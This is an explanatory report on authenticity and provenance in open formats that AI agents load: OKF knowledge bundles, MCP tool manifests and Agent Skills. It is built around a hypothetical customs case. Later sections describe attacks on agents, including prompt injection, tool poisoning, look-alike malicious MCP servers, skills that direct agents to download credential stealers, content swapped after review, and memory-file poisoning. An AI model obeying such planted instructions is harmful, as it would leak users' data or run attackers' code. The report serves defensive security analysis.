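# Governance of Open Formats for Knowledge and Tools Exchanged Between AI Agents

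## What AI agents exchange and what authenticity means

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions, such as calling tools or reading files, to carry out a task. A chatbot answers a question about import duty with text, while an agent may look up the rate, fill in the customs form and pay. To do this, the agent needs things its model did not learn in training, such as a company's own figures, access to outside software and directions for unfamiliar work. Organisations increasingly supply these as files in open formats, whose specifications anyone may read and use, and agents load files that strangers wrote. In June 2026, Google announced a scheme for finding such material and wrote that agents had no standard way, across organisations, to verify that a tool or skill is safe to connect to. The governance of these formats is largely a dispute over who should provide a standard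 way to verify this and who pays when a file turns out to be altered or wrong.

An agent works in a loop. The client, which is the software around the model, combines the user's request and any material it has fetched into a text called the context. The model processes the context and produces either an answer or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the client runs it, adds the result to the context and runs the model again.

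Much of the traffic between clients and the outside world runs over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that connects AI applications to outside tools and data. A program that offers tools or data through it is called an MCP server. The protocol's main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to release notes from Model Context Protocol (2026). That figure probably includes many automated re-installations, so it is a poor count of users, but the protocol is clearly widely used.

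### Three kinds of file

One invented case supplies the samples below: a trade association publishes customs duty rates, and a freight firm's agent uses them to file declarations.

A knowledge bundle is a folder of files that sets out facts, definitions or procedures for agents to read. In most companies, as McVeety and Hormati (2026), in *Introducing the Open Knowledge Format*, observe, this knowledge lies scattered across wikis, code comments and the heads of a few senior engineers. Under Google Cloud's Open Knowledge Format, one format for such bundles, each file is plain text with a short header and covers a single concept. The association's file on bicycle frames might look like this:

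```
---
type: Duty Rate
title: Bicycle frames
---
The import duty on bicycle frames is 6.5% of the customs value.
Use this rate for all declarations. To work out the customs
value, see [valuation](../procedures/valuation.md).
```

A tool manifest is a machine-readable description of a tool: what it does, what inputs it takes and where it runs. In MCP the client already holds the server's address when it asks for a list of tools, so each entry in the list covers only the rest. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) prescribes a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for the inputs. A customs broker's server might offer this:

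```json
{
  "name": "file_declaration",
  "description": "Submit a customs declaration and pay the duty",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "goods": { "type": "string" },
      "customs_value": { "type": "number" },
      "duty_rate": { "type": "number" }
    }
  }
}
```

The client passes the tool's description to the model, the model chooses the tool and fills in the inputs, and the client sends the call to the server. The description therefore documents the tool for people, and the model also uses it to determine when to call the tool.

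A context package is a folder of instructions, reference files and sometimes scripts that an agent loads for a kind of task. The best-known type is the Agent Skill, which the AI company Anthropic devised and released as an open standard in December 2025. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires one file, SKILL.md, with a name and a description at the top, and places no restrictions on the format of the instructions beneath:

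```
---
name: customs-declaration
description: Prepares import declarations. Use when a shipment
  has to clear customs.
---
1. Find the goods in the duty-rates bundle.
2. Multiply the customs value by the duty rate.
3. Run scripts/check_totals.py.
4. Call file_declaration.
```

The freight firm's agent could use the package, the rates and the tool in one job, each from a different publisher.

### Why such a file differs from an ordinary document

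A language model may follow instructions hidden in the text it is given to read, which is called prompt injection. A customs clerk would see that a request for the client's bank details did not belong in a printed tariff, but a model might act on it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and that nothing in this process marks one part as instruction and another as data. In the article's example, a job candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it, and the model may do so. David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection completely.

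Defences have improved since then. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a July 2026 test in which an outside firm made 720 injection attempts against Anthropic's newer models with an automated check switched on, and none succeeded. But somebody can falsify a duty rate without hiding a command in the file. If they change 6.5 to 2.5 in the sample above, the file still contains only the kind of data it should, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions won't detect the change.

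An agent may also act on the file before a person has seen it. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a process in which the client puts the name and description of every installed skill into the context at the start. The model then decides by itself whether a skill fits the task and, if so, reads all of SKILL.md. It can run a script from the folder without loading the script into its context, in which case neither a person nor the model has read the code.

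MCP's specification recommends but does not require that a person be able to refuse a tool call. People seldom refuse. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 97% of its permission requests. In August 2026 the company began making the automated check the default in place of those requests. Even a careful person who reads such a request will usually see the proposed action, a declaration at 2.5%, but not the file the figure came from.

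Existing advice to users focuses instead on whether the source is trusted. Anthropic recommends installing skills only from trusted sources and auditing any others thoroughly. Under the Model Context Protocol, clients must distrust a tool's annotations (optional notes on how the tool behaves) unless the server is trusted. Both assume that the recipient can tell which source a file really came from.

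### Digests and signatures

Here, a file is authentic if it comes from the named publisher (origin) and nobody has changed it since (integrity). Cryptography offers a way to check each property.

A digest is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Under SHA-256, a common method, it always has 64 characters, however long the file. The word "hello" gives a digest that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" with a capital gives one that begins 185f8db3. SHA-256 is designed to make it infeasible to construct a second file with the same digest. specification.website's *Agent Skills discovery* describes a draft convention for publishing skills on websites, in which an index includes a SHA-256 digest for each entry. A client can download the file, compute its digest and compare it with the one in the index. This catches a damaged download but offers little protection against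 an intruder on the website, who can replace both the file and its digest.

A digital signature removes that weakness by using a secret. The publisher generates two linked keys, keeps one private and makes the other public. To sign a file, the publisher computes its digest and uses the private key to calculate a signature from it. The recipient computes the digest of the received file and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches. The check fails if a single character has changed or if the signature was made with a different private key. An intruder without the private key can still alter the file but cannot produce a matching signature. For a whole folder, the publisher can sign a list of the digests of all its files, which also reveals whether any file has been added or removed.

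According to the *digital signature* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, a properly implemented signature provides non-repudiation as well as proof of origin and integrity. This means the signer cannot easily deny the signature later, and the recipient can show it to a third party, such as a court, as evidence of who signed.

All of this depends on knowing whose key it is. A fraudster can generate a pair of keys in a second and publish the public one under the association's name, and signatures made with the fraudster's private key will pass the test. IEEE's *Digital signatures* explains that, on the web, organisations called certificate authorities address this by signing certificates to vouch that a public key belongs to a given domain or person. The publisher must also keep control of its means of signing. SLSA's *Mini Shai Hulud* (2026) analyses an attack on the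 TanStack software packages in which the automated system that built the packages exposed its own signing identity.

### Four questions about a file

People often call a file "verified" without specifying what anyone verified. The word can refer to four different matters:

- who issued the file
- whether anyone has altered it since
- whether it is still current
- whether it is true and safe

If the recipient can tie the signing key to the publisher, a valid signature shows only who issued the file and that no one has altered it since it was signed.

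A less obvious gap is that a valid signature doesn't show that a bundle is still current. If the duty on bicycle frames changes on 1 January, a bundle that the association signed the previous spring will still pass the signature test in February. Anyone who controls a copy can exploit this by continuing to serve the old version unaltered. *Open Knowledge format v0.2 tackles agentic trust* (McVeety and Hormati, 2026) distinguishes between whether a statement still holds and whether the file is the latest version. If the association is slow to publish, even its latest bundle will be out of date.

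Truth and safety are properties of the content, so somebody has to judge the content. For a duty rate, that means comparing the figure with the official tariff. For a context package, it means working out what the instructions and scripts would do. A bundle can be true but unsafe, for example if its rates are right but one file contains an instruction to forward invoices to an outside address. Software publishers met this limit earlier. *Generating provenance statements*, from npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, warns users that provenance (here a verifiable link from a package to its source code and build) "does not guarantee the package has no malicious code".

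Conversely, an unsigned file from an unknown author may be accurate. A signature gives recipients a reason to judge the file by its publisher's reputation, and someone to hold to account if the file is wrong. How useful this is depends on the publisher.

### The parties and the customs case

Suppose the trade association publishes its bundle of duty rates, free for anyone to use. A registry, a service that lists or hosts files so that agents can find them, copies the bundle. The freight firm's agent fetches the registry's copy, reads that the duty on bicycle frames is 2.5%, and files declarations for frames with a total customs value of $2 million. The firm pays $50,000. The legal rate is 6.5%, so the firm owed $130,000, and some months later the customs authority demands the missing $80,000. By then the firm has settled its accounts with the customers whose goods it cleared, so it bears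 the loss unless it can pass it to somebody else.

Six parties had some part in the payment, apart from anyone who tampered with the file.

| Party | What it does | In the customs case |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Writes the content | An analyst at the association, or an agent working for it |
| Publisher | Issues the file under its own name, and signs it if anyone does | The trade association |
| Registry | Lists or hosts the file | The service that copied the bundle |
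| Format maintainer | Decides what the format's specification requires | Google Cloud, if the bundle follows the Open Knowledge Format |
| Client developer | Builds the software that fetches the file and gives it to the model | The company that supplied the firm's agent software |
| Deployer | Puts the agent to work and decides what it may read and do | The freight firm |

One organisation can hold several of these positions. Google Cloud maintains the Open Knowledge Format and also offers an agent that writes bundles and a catalogue that stores them. The author may not be a person. McVeety and Hormati point out that a page written by a human carries an implicit guarantee, because readers can hold the writer accountable, and that this guarantee disappears when an agent generates ten thousand entries overnight. The publisher is then the nearest party anyone can hold accountable.

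Who should have prevented the loss depends on how the wrong figure got into the file. It could have got there in two ways, and in both cases the firm sees a bundle under the association's name, a rate of 2.5% and a demand for $80,000.

In variant A, the association published the correct rate, 6.5%, but somebody altered it in the registry's copy, so that copy is not authentic. If the association had signed the bundle and the client had checked the signature against a key it knew to be the association's, the check would have failed before the agent read the rate. The registry could also have found the change by comparing its copy with the original.

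In variant B the association itself published 2.5% by mistake and the registry copied the bundle faithfully, so the file is authentic but the rate is wrong. A signature would pass every test, and a client that relied on it would trust the false rate more than an unsigned one. To catch the error, the association would have had to compare the rate with the official tariff before publishing, or the freight firm would have had to do so before paying. The firm could still use the signature afterwards as evidence that the wrong figure came from the association.

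## What knowledge and tool formats say about their own origin

In the customs case, the freight firm's agent had a rate and the association's name on the bundle, but no record of who had looked up the rate, when, or in which edition of the tariff. A format can provide fields for these details, and Google Cloud's Open Knowledge Format (OKF) provides more of them than MCP or Agent Skills does.

### One required field

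In version 0.1 of OKF, which Google Cloud published on 12 June 2026, a bundle's files are in Markdown (plain text with simple marks for headings and links), with headers that list field names and values in YAML notation. The only required field for a concept is `type`, whose value can be any text. According to the specification, as quoted in okf-schema, a stricter outside implementation, nobody registers these values centrally and reading software must tolerate unfamiliar ones. The trade association could write "Duty Rate" where another publisher writes "Tariff Line", and both files would conform.

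The specification also recommends, but does not require, a title, a description, a link to the thing described, tags and a timestamp. According to *I built a validator for Google's Open Knowledge Format*, a developer's account of converting his own notes, reading software must accept a concept that has only a valid `type` and must tolerate broken links. Google's own bundle-writing program, however, required a title, a description and a timestamp.

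Very little of this concerns origin. A concept's identity is its file path, so a file called `rates/bicycle-frames` could come from the association or from anyone else. None of the recommended fields names an author. The timestamp gives the date of the last change, which may differ from the date when a statement takes effect. Thor Henning Hetland, who develops a related format called the Knowledge Context Protocol, raised this in a June 2026 discussion on GitHub, where Google keeps the specification. His example was the EU AI Act, a single document whose obligations begin on three different dates. An agent that has only the date of the last change may apply a rule before it is in force. The same could happen with a duty rate that the association publishes in December for the following January.

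### The fields added in version 0.2

Version 0.2 followed on 24 July 2026. Outside contributors had asked whether anyone could trust a bundle once agents were writing to it, and McVeety and Hormati responded with a set of optional fields. They put them in the header because a reader decides whether a concept is relevant and trustworthy before opening most files, and a short header costs a model much less to process than the full text. With the new fields, the association's file might look like this:

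```
---
type: Duty Rate
title: Bicycle frames
status: stable
generated: { by: rates_agent/2.1, at: 2026-06-30T14:00:00Z }
verified:
  - { by: process:tariff-check, at: 2026-07-01T02:00:00Z }
  - { by: human:p.brandt, at: 2026-07-01T09:00:00Z }
stale_after: 2027-01-01T00:00:00Z
sources:
  - id: tariff
    resource: /references/tariff-2026.md
---
The import duty on bicycle frames is 6.5% of the customs
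value.[^tariff]
```

`sources` lists the material behind the concept. Each entry needs a `resource`, which can be a web address, a path inside the bundle or a description such as "all queries in project X". An entry can also give the source's author, the date it last changed and how often people use it. The footnote in the sample points to the entry's `id`, so a reader can trace that one sentence to the tariff. *Open Knowledge Format (OKF)* (2026), an October review on the blog dsebastien.net, describes the subfields, and none of them is a digest. A reader who follows the pointer therefore cannot check whether the tariff has changed since the concept's author used it.

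The `generated` field records the producer of the current text and the time of its last meaningful change. Agents appear as a name and a version number, people have the prefix `human:`, and automated jobs have the prefix `process:`.

`verified` is a list of confirmations, each with a name and a time. It is separate from `generated` because the writer and the checker may be different. In the sample, an agent wrote the file, a nightly job compared the rate with the tariff, and an employee approved it the next morning.

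The `status` field can be draft, stable or deprecated. A concept without the field counts as stable, the most confident of the three values, even if its publisher never thought about the field. Google's sample bundle for Acme, a fictional retailer, marks an old formula for gross margin as deprecated because the company changed its cost accounting in February 2026. The file stays in the bundle so that analysts can reproduce earlier reports.

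`stale_after` gives the date from which readers should treat the concept as out of date. McVeety and Hormati chose a fixed date over a period such as ninety days so that software can compare two dates without knowing when anyone fetched the file. This partly solves the problem of old copies that still pass a signature test, because a client that respects the field would stop using the sample on 1 January 2027. But the date is a forecast, so if the government changes the duty in October, the header won't show it until the association issues a new file. Slobodan Manić, a web consultant who upgraded his own bundle, writes in Search Engine Journal's *Open Knowledge Format v0.2 Adds A Trust Layer* that this field was the one that made him stop and think, because he had to decide how fast each concept would age. He gave one three months and another a year.

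Version 0.2 still has no field for the date on which a statement takes effect, so Hetland's objection stands.

### Three tiers and no score

From the `verified` list, a reader works out a trust tier:

| Entries under `verified` | Tier |
|---|---|
| None | Unverified |
| Only agents or automated jobs | Machine-confirmed |
| At least one person | Human-reviewed |

The sample file is human-reviewed. Without the employee's entry it would be machine-confirmed, and without either entry it would be unverified. The tier does not depend on who wrote the file. docs.rs' *okf*, which documents an independent implementation in the Rust programming language, gives two examples. A travel policy written by a Gemini model is human-reviewed because a member of the HR staff checked it. A mileage formula from a finance employee gets the lower tier, machine-confirmed, because only an automated test has checked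 it.

The tiers are advisory and do not control access. A company could set its executive dashboard to show only human-reviewed figures and let a test system use any figures it finds.

McVeety and Hormati left out a numerical credibility score, arguing that it is subjective, does not carry over from one reader to another and "goes stale the moment it's written". Anyone who wants a score can calculate one from the recorded signals. Leaving this to readers seems right to me, because a firm about to pay duty needs more assurance than a student writing an essay, and only readers know what they need the information for.

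The tier is a coarse grade, and under version 0.2 it can mislead. In the Rust implementation it depends only on whether any name in the list begins with `human:`. If an agent rewrites the duty rate a week after the employee checked it and leaves the employee's entry in place, the concept is still labelled human-reviewed. A reader could notice by comparing the dates in `generated` and `verified`, but would have to think to do so. Google has since addressed this. *Introducing OKF v0.3* (McVeety and Hormati, 2026) announced on 18 November that the tiers would now reflect agents' edits.

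Copying can also change a tier. In August Google documented a way to load bundles into its catalogue, Knowledge Catalog. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that the catalogue stores `verified` but cannot search by it, so an agent has to fetch each record before it can filter by tier. The October review on dsebastien.net describes a connector to the same catalogue that transfers only seven header fields, including `generated` and `sources` but not `verified`. A verified concept copied through this connector arrives as unverified, which at least errs on the side of caution.

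### Checking a calculation

The remaining addition in version 0.2 deals with figures that an agent calculates. Suppose a customer asks the freight firm how much duty it has paid on the customer's behalf. The agent could write its own database query, and a small mistake in the query would produce a plausible but wrong total. An Attested Computation is a type of concept that contains an approved query together with the means of checking that the agent really used it:

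```
---
type: Attested Computation
title: Duty paid for a customer
runtime: bigquery
parameters:
  - { name: customer, type: string, required: true }
executor:
  resource: /skills/run_query.md
  receipt: [job_id, sql, result]
attester:
  resource: /attesters/sql_equality.py
---
# Computation
SELECT SUM(duty_paid) FROM declarations
WHERE customer = @customer AND status = 'accepted'
```

The procedure has four steps:

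1. The agent fills in the customer's name. It may supply values for the declared parameters but must not edit the query.
2. The client runs the query by following the instructions under `executor`. The run returns a receipt with the job number, the query that the database executed and the result, say $130,000.
3. The attester, an ordinary program with no language model in it, compares the executed query with the approved one and the figure on display with the result.
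4. If either comparison fails, the client refuses to show the figure.

In Google's sample bundle, the attester first removes comments and extra spaces from both queries and capitalizes known keywords, so that differences in formatting do not matter. It then requires the queries to be identical. If the agent had dropped the condition `status = 'accepted'`, the total would include rejected declarations and the check would fail. It would also fail if the agent ran the right query but misreported the total as $103,000. The attester only compares text and numbers, so an instruction hidden in the data cannot make it approve a result, as it might with a model.

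A pass proves that one run used the approved query with the stated inputs and that the displayed figure is the result, but not that the query should have been approved or that the database entries are correct. McVeety and Hormati point out that a stale definition can still pass. They also say that a swapped computation file fails the check, but this is true only if the attester has an untouched copy to compare against. In the sample bundle, the query and the attester are files in the same folder. Anyone who can rewrite the folder before it reaches the client can replace the query, and the client will then confirm that the agent ran the replacement.

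PPC Land notes that neither the receipt nor the verdict goes back into the bundle either, so a firm that expects a dispute has to keep its own copies. The method also does not help with plain statements of fact. The 6.5% duty comes from a legal text, not from a query, so the method helps with neither variant of the customs case.

### A reviewer's name is only text

Google's example of a verified concept, which Search Engine Journal reproduces, contains the entry `human:jsmith@acme` and a time. Anyone with a text editor can type that line. The Rust toolkit also lets users set the author identity on the command line, as in `--author "human:sarah"`. The prefix therefore does not prove that a person verified the concept, and readers can rely on the tier based on it only as far as they trust whoever supplied the file.

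In variant A of the customs case, somebody changes 6.5 to 2.5 in the registry's copy. If they leave the header unchanged, the file still carries the name of an employee who checked a different number, and a client that admits only human-reviewed concepts accepts it. They could also postpone `stale_after` by five years. The fields are more useful in variant B, where the association is honest but has made a mistake. A firm could prefer files that somebody claims to have compared with the tariff, or follow `sources` to the tariff and compare them itself.

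Honest publishers can even rank below dishonest ones. specification.website's *Open Knowledge Format (OKF) bundle* explains that the site publishes its own guidance as an OKF bundle but omits `generated` and `verified` because it has no page-by-page records of who wrote or checked what. It warns other publishers against inferring verification from a maintainer's general approval. Because the site omits these fields, all its concepts rank as unverified, below those of a publisher who made up a reviewer.

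Errors can also occur without bad intent. wiki.enola.dev's *Open Knowledge Format (OKF)* (2026) is a concept file about OKF itself that an AI model generated on 25 August 2026. Its `sources` entry gives 1 July as the date the OKF specification last changed. But the specification changed on 21 August, when, according to the dsebastien.net review, Google began to require a time zone offset in every timestamp. The file still conforms to the format because conformance does not require the dates to be correct.

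Within one organisation, this may not matter much. Hetland observes that a company can trust a file in its own repository because access controls limit who can write there and a change history shows who did. He argues that this implicit trust breaks down once knowledge passes between organisations, for example when a supplier's files reach a customer's agents. His protocol attaches signatures to each unit of knowledge, and the company Lemma has released an optional signed extension of OKF.

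### The proposal to say so in the specification

PPC Land reported in August that the OKF specification had no authentication, authorisation or provenance signing. Version 0.3 adds stricter conformance rules, licensing information and ways to retire or move knowledge, but Google's summary of the changes does not include signatures.

Three days after the first release, therealfatleeadama submitted *okf*, a set of amendments, on GitHub. It proposed a new section on trust and safety, which would have stated openly that OKF has no built-in guarantee of authenticity and that reading software must treat a bundle's contents as untrusted data, never as instructions. The stated reason was that organisations are meant to exchange bundles and let agents use them. On 21 June the proposal was still open, and the one other contributor who had commented had discussed only which filenames a validator should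 ignore. In August Google moved the specification to a new repository and stopped maintaining the folder that the proposal would have amended.

The proposed wording would have made it clear to developers that a tier is a claim by the publisher, though it would not have stopped anyone from forging a file. The clarification matters because anyone who knows words like "verified" and "attestation" from cryptography would take them to mean more than a publisher's claim.

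Google argues that keeping every field optional helps adoption. In June, McVeety and Hormati wrote that a knowledge format gets its value from how many parties use it, and that anyone should be able to produce a bundle without special software. Each required field would exclude some existing collection of notes. They also argue that a missing optional field is informative, since a reader can tell a verified concept from an unverified one and decide how to treat each.

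The argument from adoption is strong for fields that a publisher fills in by hand. If `verified` were compulsory, specification.website would have had to invent a reviewer or give up the format, and readers would have learned nothing from the resulting entries. A signature is different because a forger cannot simply type one. Requiring signatures would exclude people who have no keys, and somebody would still have to establish whose keys they are. But a format can define a standard, optional field for a signature, as OKF does for a reviewer's name, and the argument from adoption is not a reason to leave it out.

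### MCP and Agent Skills

MCP splits its information between two kinds of record. The first, a `server.json` file, describes a whole server for a registry. It gives the server's name, description and version number, along with the download location of its package or the address to connect to. It can also link to the source code. The name is based on an internet domain or GitHub account, as in `com.example/customs`, so it identifies the publisher in a form that a registry can check. For some kinds of package, the file also includes a SHA-256 digest of the download. An OKF header has neither a checkable publisher name nor a digest, but `server.json` has no standard field for a reviewer, an expiry date or the sources of a claim.

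The second record, the entry for each tool, has no standard field for author, date or signature, so the connection that delivered the description of `file_declaration` is the only evidence of where that description came from.

An Agent Skill's SKILL.md file must include a name and description, and can also include a licence, compatibility requirements and the tools the skill may use. Publishers often add an author and a version in a free-form list of further details, but anyone can type these in, as with a reviewer's name in OKF.

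| Record | Who is behind it | Sources, review and expiry | Protection against changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OKF concept, v0.2 | Optional names of writer and reviewers | Optional fields for all three | None |
| MCP `server.json` | Server name tied to a domain or account | None | Digest for some packages |
| MCP tool entry | No field | None | None |
| SKILL.md | Optional free text | None | None |

How much information a format contains has little to do with how widely people use it. The Agentic AI Foundation now hosts the Agent Skills format. In the foundation's October 2026 announcement, *Agent Skills*, Jones counts more than 70 agent platforms that support skills, over a million published skills and nearly 280 million installations.

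### Whether any agents read OKF

Every program that wrote or read OKF at its launch came from Google, according to the dsebastien.net review. Google's Knowledge Catalog takes in bundles and serves them to Google's agents. PPC Land found no adoption figures or named customers in the August documentation, and no mention of any other catalogue that accepts the format. By then the project had about 8,600 GitHub stars, which measure interest rather than use.

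Besides the Rust toolkit, outside developers have built several validators, a publishing engine, a memory system for agents and an importer for Hetland's protocol. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *okf* (2026), a security audit from September, examined a third-party skill that lets an agent process bundles from elsewhere. It rated the skill safe but noted that reading outside files inherently exposes an agent to prompt injection. In November Google released two skills of its own that let coding agents write and read bundles.

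These tools show that agents outside Google can read OKF, but not that they do so in regular work or that any of them treats unverified concepts differently from human-reviewed ones. Manić, who has published an OKF bundle on his own site since June, wrote in August that no AI agent reads a website's OKF bundle.

However, an agent can open a Markdown file without special software. If the freight firm's client doesn't support OKF, it may pass the whole file to the model, including the header. The model then receives the line with the employee's name as ordinary text, with no rule for how much weight to give it, and may treat it as evidence that the rate is correct.

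## How false and altered files reach agents

In the customs case, either somebody altered the registry's copy or the association itself published a wrong rate. Attackers and researchers have found other routes too. Sorted by the link that breaks, the failures are:

- a look-alike name: a stranger publishes under a name that users take for the association's
- a stolen account: an attacker publishes from the association's own account
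- a change after approval: a file or tool is harmless when somebody reviews it and harmful later
- an altered copy: an intermediary delivers something other than what the association published (variant A)
- hidden instructions: the file contains commands for the model in a place where people seldom look
- an authentic file with false content: the association signs and publishes a wrong rate (variant B)

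A single attack often uses several of these.

### Look-alike names

According to The Hacker News (2025), the first malicious MCP server that researchers found in public use was an npm package called postmark-mcp. It copied an official server of the same name on GitHub that lets AI assistants send email through Postmark. Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, found that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked properly. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added one line of code that sent its developer a blind copy of every outgoing email.

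Paubox puts total downloads at 1,643. Koi estimated from weekly downloads that between 3,000 and 15,000 emails may have leaked, but Expert Insights cautions in *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* that the true figure is unknown and may be smaller. Koi's monitoring software flagged the package, and the developer deleted it from npm after Koi got in touch. The deletion did not remove copies already on users' computers. A signature would have helped only users who knew which key was Postmark's.

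A much larger wave of malicious uploads followed on ClawHub, the marketplace for skills used by OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. Secure Blink dates the first to 27 January 2026. At the start of February, Koi audited all 2,857 skills there and found that 341 were malicious. The Hacker News (2026) reports that 335 of these belonged to one campaign. They had plausible names such as solana-wallet-tracker and listed a fake "prerequisite", a program that steals data from Macs. By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700.

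Any GitHub account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub, according to VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*. The article counts more malicious skills than Koi did and traces them to only 12 accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. Signatures would have made little difference, since most users didn't expect a wallet tracker to come from any particular publisher.

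OpenClaw's creator first responded by adding a feature for users to report bad skills. Within about a week, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, would scan everything published on its marketplace, ClawHub. According to *OpenClaw Turns to VirusTotal After Malicious Skills Expose Agent Security Gaps* (Verma, 2026), ClawHub computes each skill's SHA-256 digest and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If the digest isn't there, VirusTotal scans the skill. ClawHub automatically approves skills with a safe result and shows suspicious ones with a warning.

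According to TechInformed, the announcement included a caution that scanning was "not a silver bullet". Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that a malicious skill needs no conventional exploit because it can act through the agent's logged-in sessions. In November, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) gave a further count, so the problem continued after the February clean-up.

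### Stolen accounts and abandoned names

If an attacker takes over the association's own account, users still see the right name and a familiar history. In September 2025, a single phishing email let attackers compromise more than 18 npm packages, according to Expert Insights.

Skills have a related weakness that requires no theft. Two large marketplaces, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, rely on GitHub for downloads instead of hosting their own copies. When a GitHub user changes their username, somebody else may be able to register the old one and create a repository with the same name as the original, so that the marketplace's link leads to the new owner's files. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Context Matters* by registering such usernames. They found seven repositories open to takeover, containing 121 skills, and kept the usernames so that nobody else could use them.

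The most popular affected skill on Skills.sh had 2,032 downloads, but the median was 25. GitHub permanently retires the names of repositories that pass a download threshold, which limits the danger for popular projects. ClawHub avoids this danger by distributing the files itself.

A signature would protect against this kind of takeover if the client remembered the previous owner's key, because the new owner would not have it. It would also protect against a stolen password if the publisher kept the signing key separately. But if the attacker controls the system that signs releases, as in the TanStack case, the malicious file gets a valid signature.

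### Changes after approval

Agents use a file some time after a reviewer has examined it. Attackers exploited this delay in what was probably the largest skill attack of the second half of 2026, measured by installs. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces the attack day by day.

On 2 July an attacker created a GitHub organisation called getpaperclipai, imitating paperclipai, the maker of the AI tool Paperclip, and copied the entire real project into it. By 5 July the copied skills were listed on Skills.sh, still unchanged, and one already showed 2,264 installs. On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide that directed agents to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The program searched more than 100 file locations for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent back what it found. That day the skills reached eighth place on the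 registry's trending list.

Zenity Labs noticed the malicious skills late on 1 August, while looking for examples for a conference talk. The counters then showed more than 1.7 million installs. That total is a poor guide to the number of victims because it combines several skills that refer to one another and can count the same user repeatedly. Vercel, which runs Skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the files within 12 hours of the report. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* points out that people who had already installed the skills still had to delete them by hand.

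The same attacker also uploaded two packages to PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Researchers who watch PyPI caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour, whereas the malicious skills stayed up for three weeks. Zenity (2026) reports another malicious skill that was installed more than 250,000 times over several months. Zenity sells security products and used these findings to launch one, but the Paperclip account includes enough detail for others to check.

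An agent can receive altered instructions even if the reviewed file never changes. In June 2026 the security company AIR built a harmless test skill that linked to instructions on a website. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's own count, reached 26,000 agents. AIR then replaced the content behind the link. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traces the skill's submission and review on GitHub and explains that scanners could not have caught the switch because the later content did not exist when they ran. A signature on the skill would have stayed valid, because it covers the link but not the linked page.

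Changes to MCP servers are common and hard to see. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026 and compared successive versions of the 8,900 that had more than one. About 41% had changed a description or a destination while keeping the same identifiers. Most of these changes were rewritten descriptions, which may be only better wording. But 370 servers had a new remote address on a different host, so a client calling the same server would reach another machine. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but notes that neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

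The registry also keeps no record of the tools themselves, so if the customs broker rewrote the description of `file_declaration`, the registry's history would not show it.

### Altered copies

The closest documented parallel to variant A is a software flaw that researchers disclosed, with no known attack that used it. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that in September 2026 AIR announced a vulnerability called Plugin4Shell in four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Marketplaces fix a plugin to its reviewed version by recording that version's hash, which works like a digest. The agents requested the version with that hash but never checked that the files they received matched it. An attacker who could supply different files could therefore run code on the user's computer without the user clicking anything.

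The marketplaces had recorded the right value, but the clients did not compare it with anything. A signature on the association's bundle would also be useless to a client that did not check it.

### Hidden instructions

Tool poisoning means putting instructions for the model into a tool's description, which the user may never see. Researchers have shown in laboratories that this works, but Kraishan searched the code of 14,353 servers from the official registry and found no cases. The search used text patterns, so it would have missed disguised wording. The result suggests that the plain form used in published demonstrations is very rare in the registry.

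Attackers hide instructions in skills. The main files of the fake Paperclip skills described legitimate work, and the harmful command was in the setup guide, which an agent opens only when it has to install Paperclip. Other skills in the family directed the agent to the skill that contained the guide, so anyone who reviewed one of those on its own would have found nothing wrong. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* reports a 2026 scan of 134,934 skills from three marketplaces that found 82 with a harmful function concealed inside a useful one.

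Some agents keep notes in a memory file that they reread in later sessions. ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* warns that a malicious skill can write instructions into this file and that they may remain there indefinitely after the user removes the skill. The instructions are no longer linked to the skill's publisher, so there is no signature to check and no registry can withdraw them.

### Authentic files with false content

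An attacker could also plant a false statement, rather than a command, in the same memory file or any other store of knowledge that an agent consults. The attacks above involved no falsified facts. They aimed to steal data or run code, and scanners look for signs of both. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), an analysis of 67,453 skills, found that "malicious" verdicts rested mainly on malware in the accompanying code. A false statement, such as a wrong duty rate, comes with no code and contacts no server, so a lack of reported cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried planting one.

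Some files already contain honest mistakes. The AI-written OKF concept, for example, gives the wrong date for its own source. A malicious publisher can also pass a check of where a file came from. The Paperclip attacker released one of the PyPI packages through an automated login that ties a package to a GitHub repository. The package did come from that repository, but the repository belonged to the attacker.

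### How common malicious files are

Published estimates of the share of bad skills range from less than 1% to more than 40%, largely because the studies count different things.

Some studies measure what tools could do. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) found that 27.2% of 1,360 MCP servers had at least one tool that could play a part in an attack, for example by reading private data or sending data over a network. A legitimate email tool could be counted because it sends data over a network.

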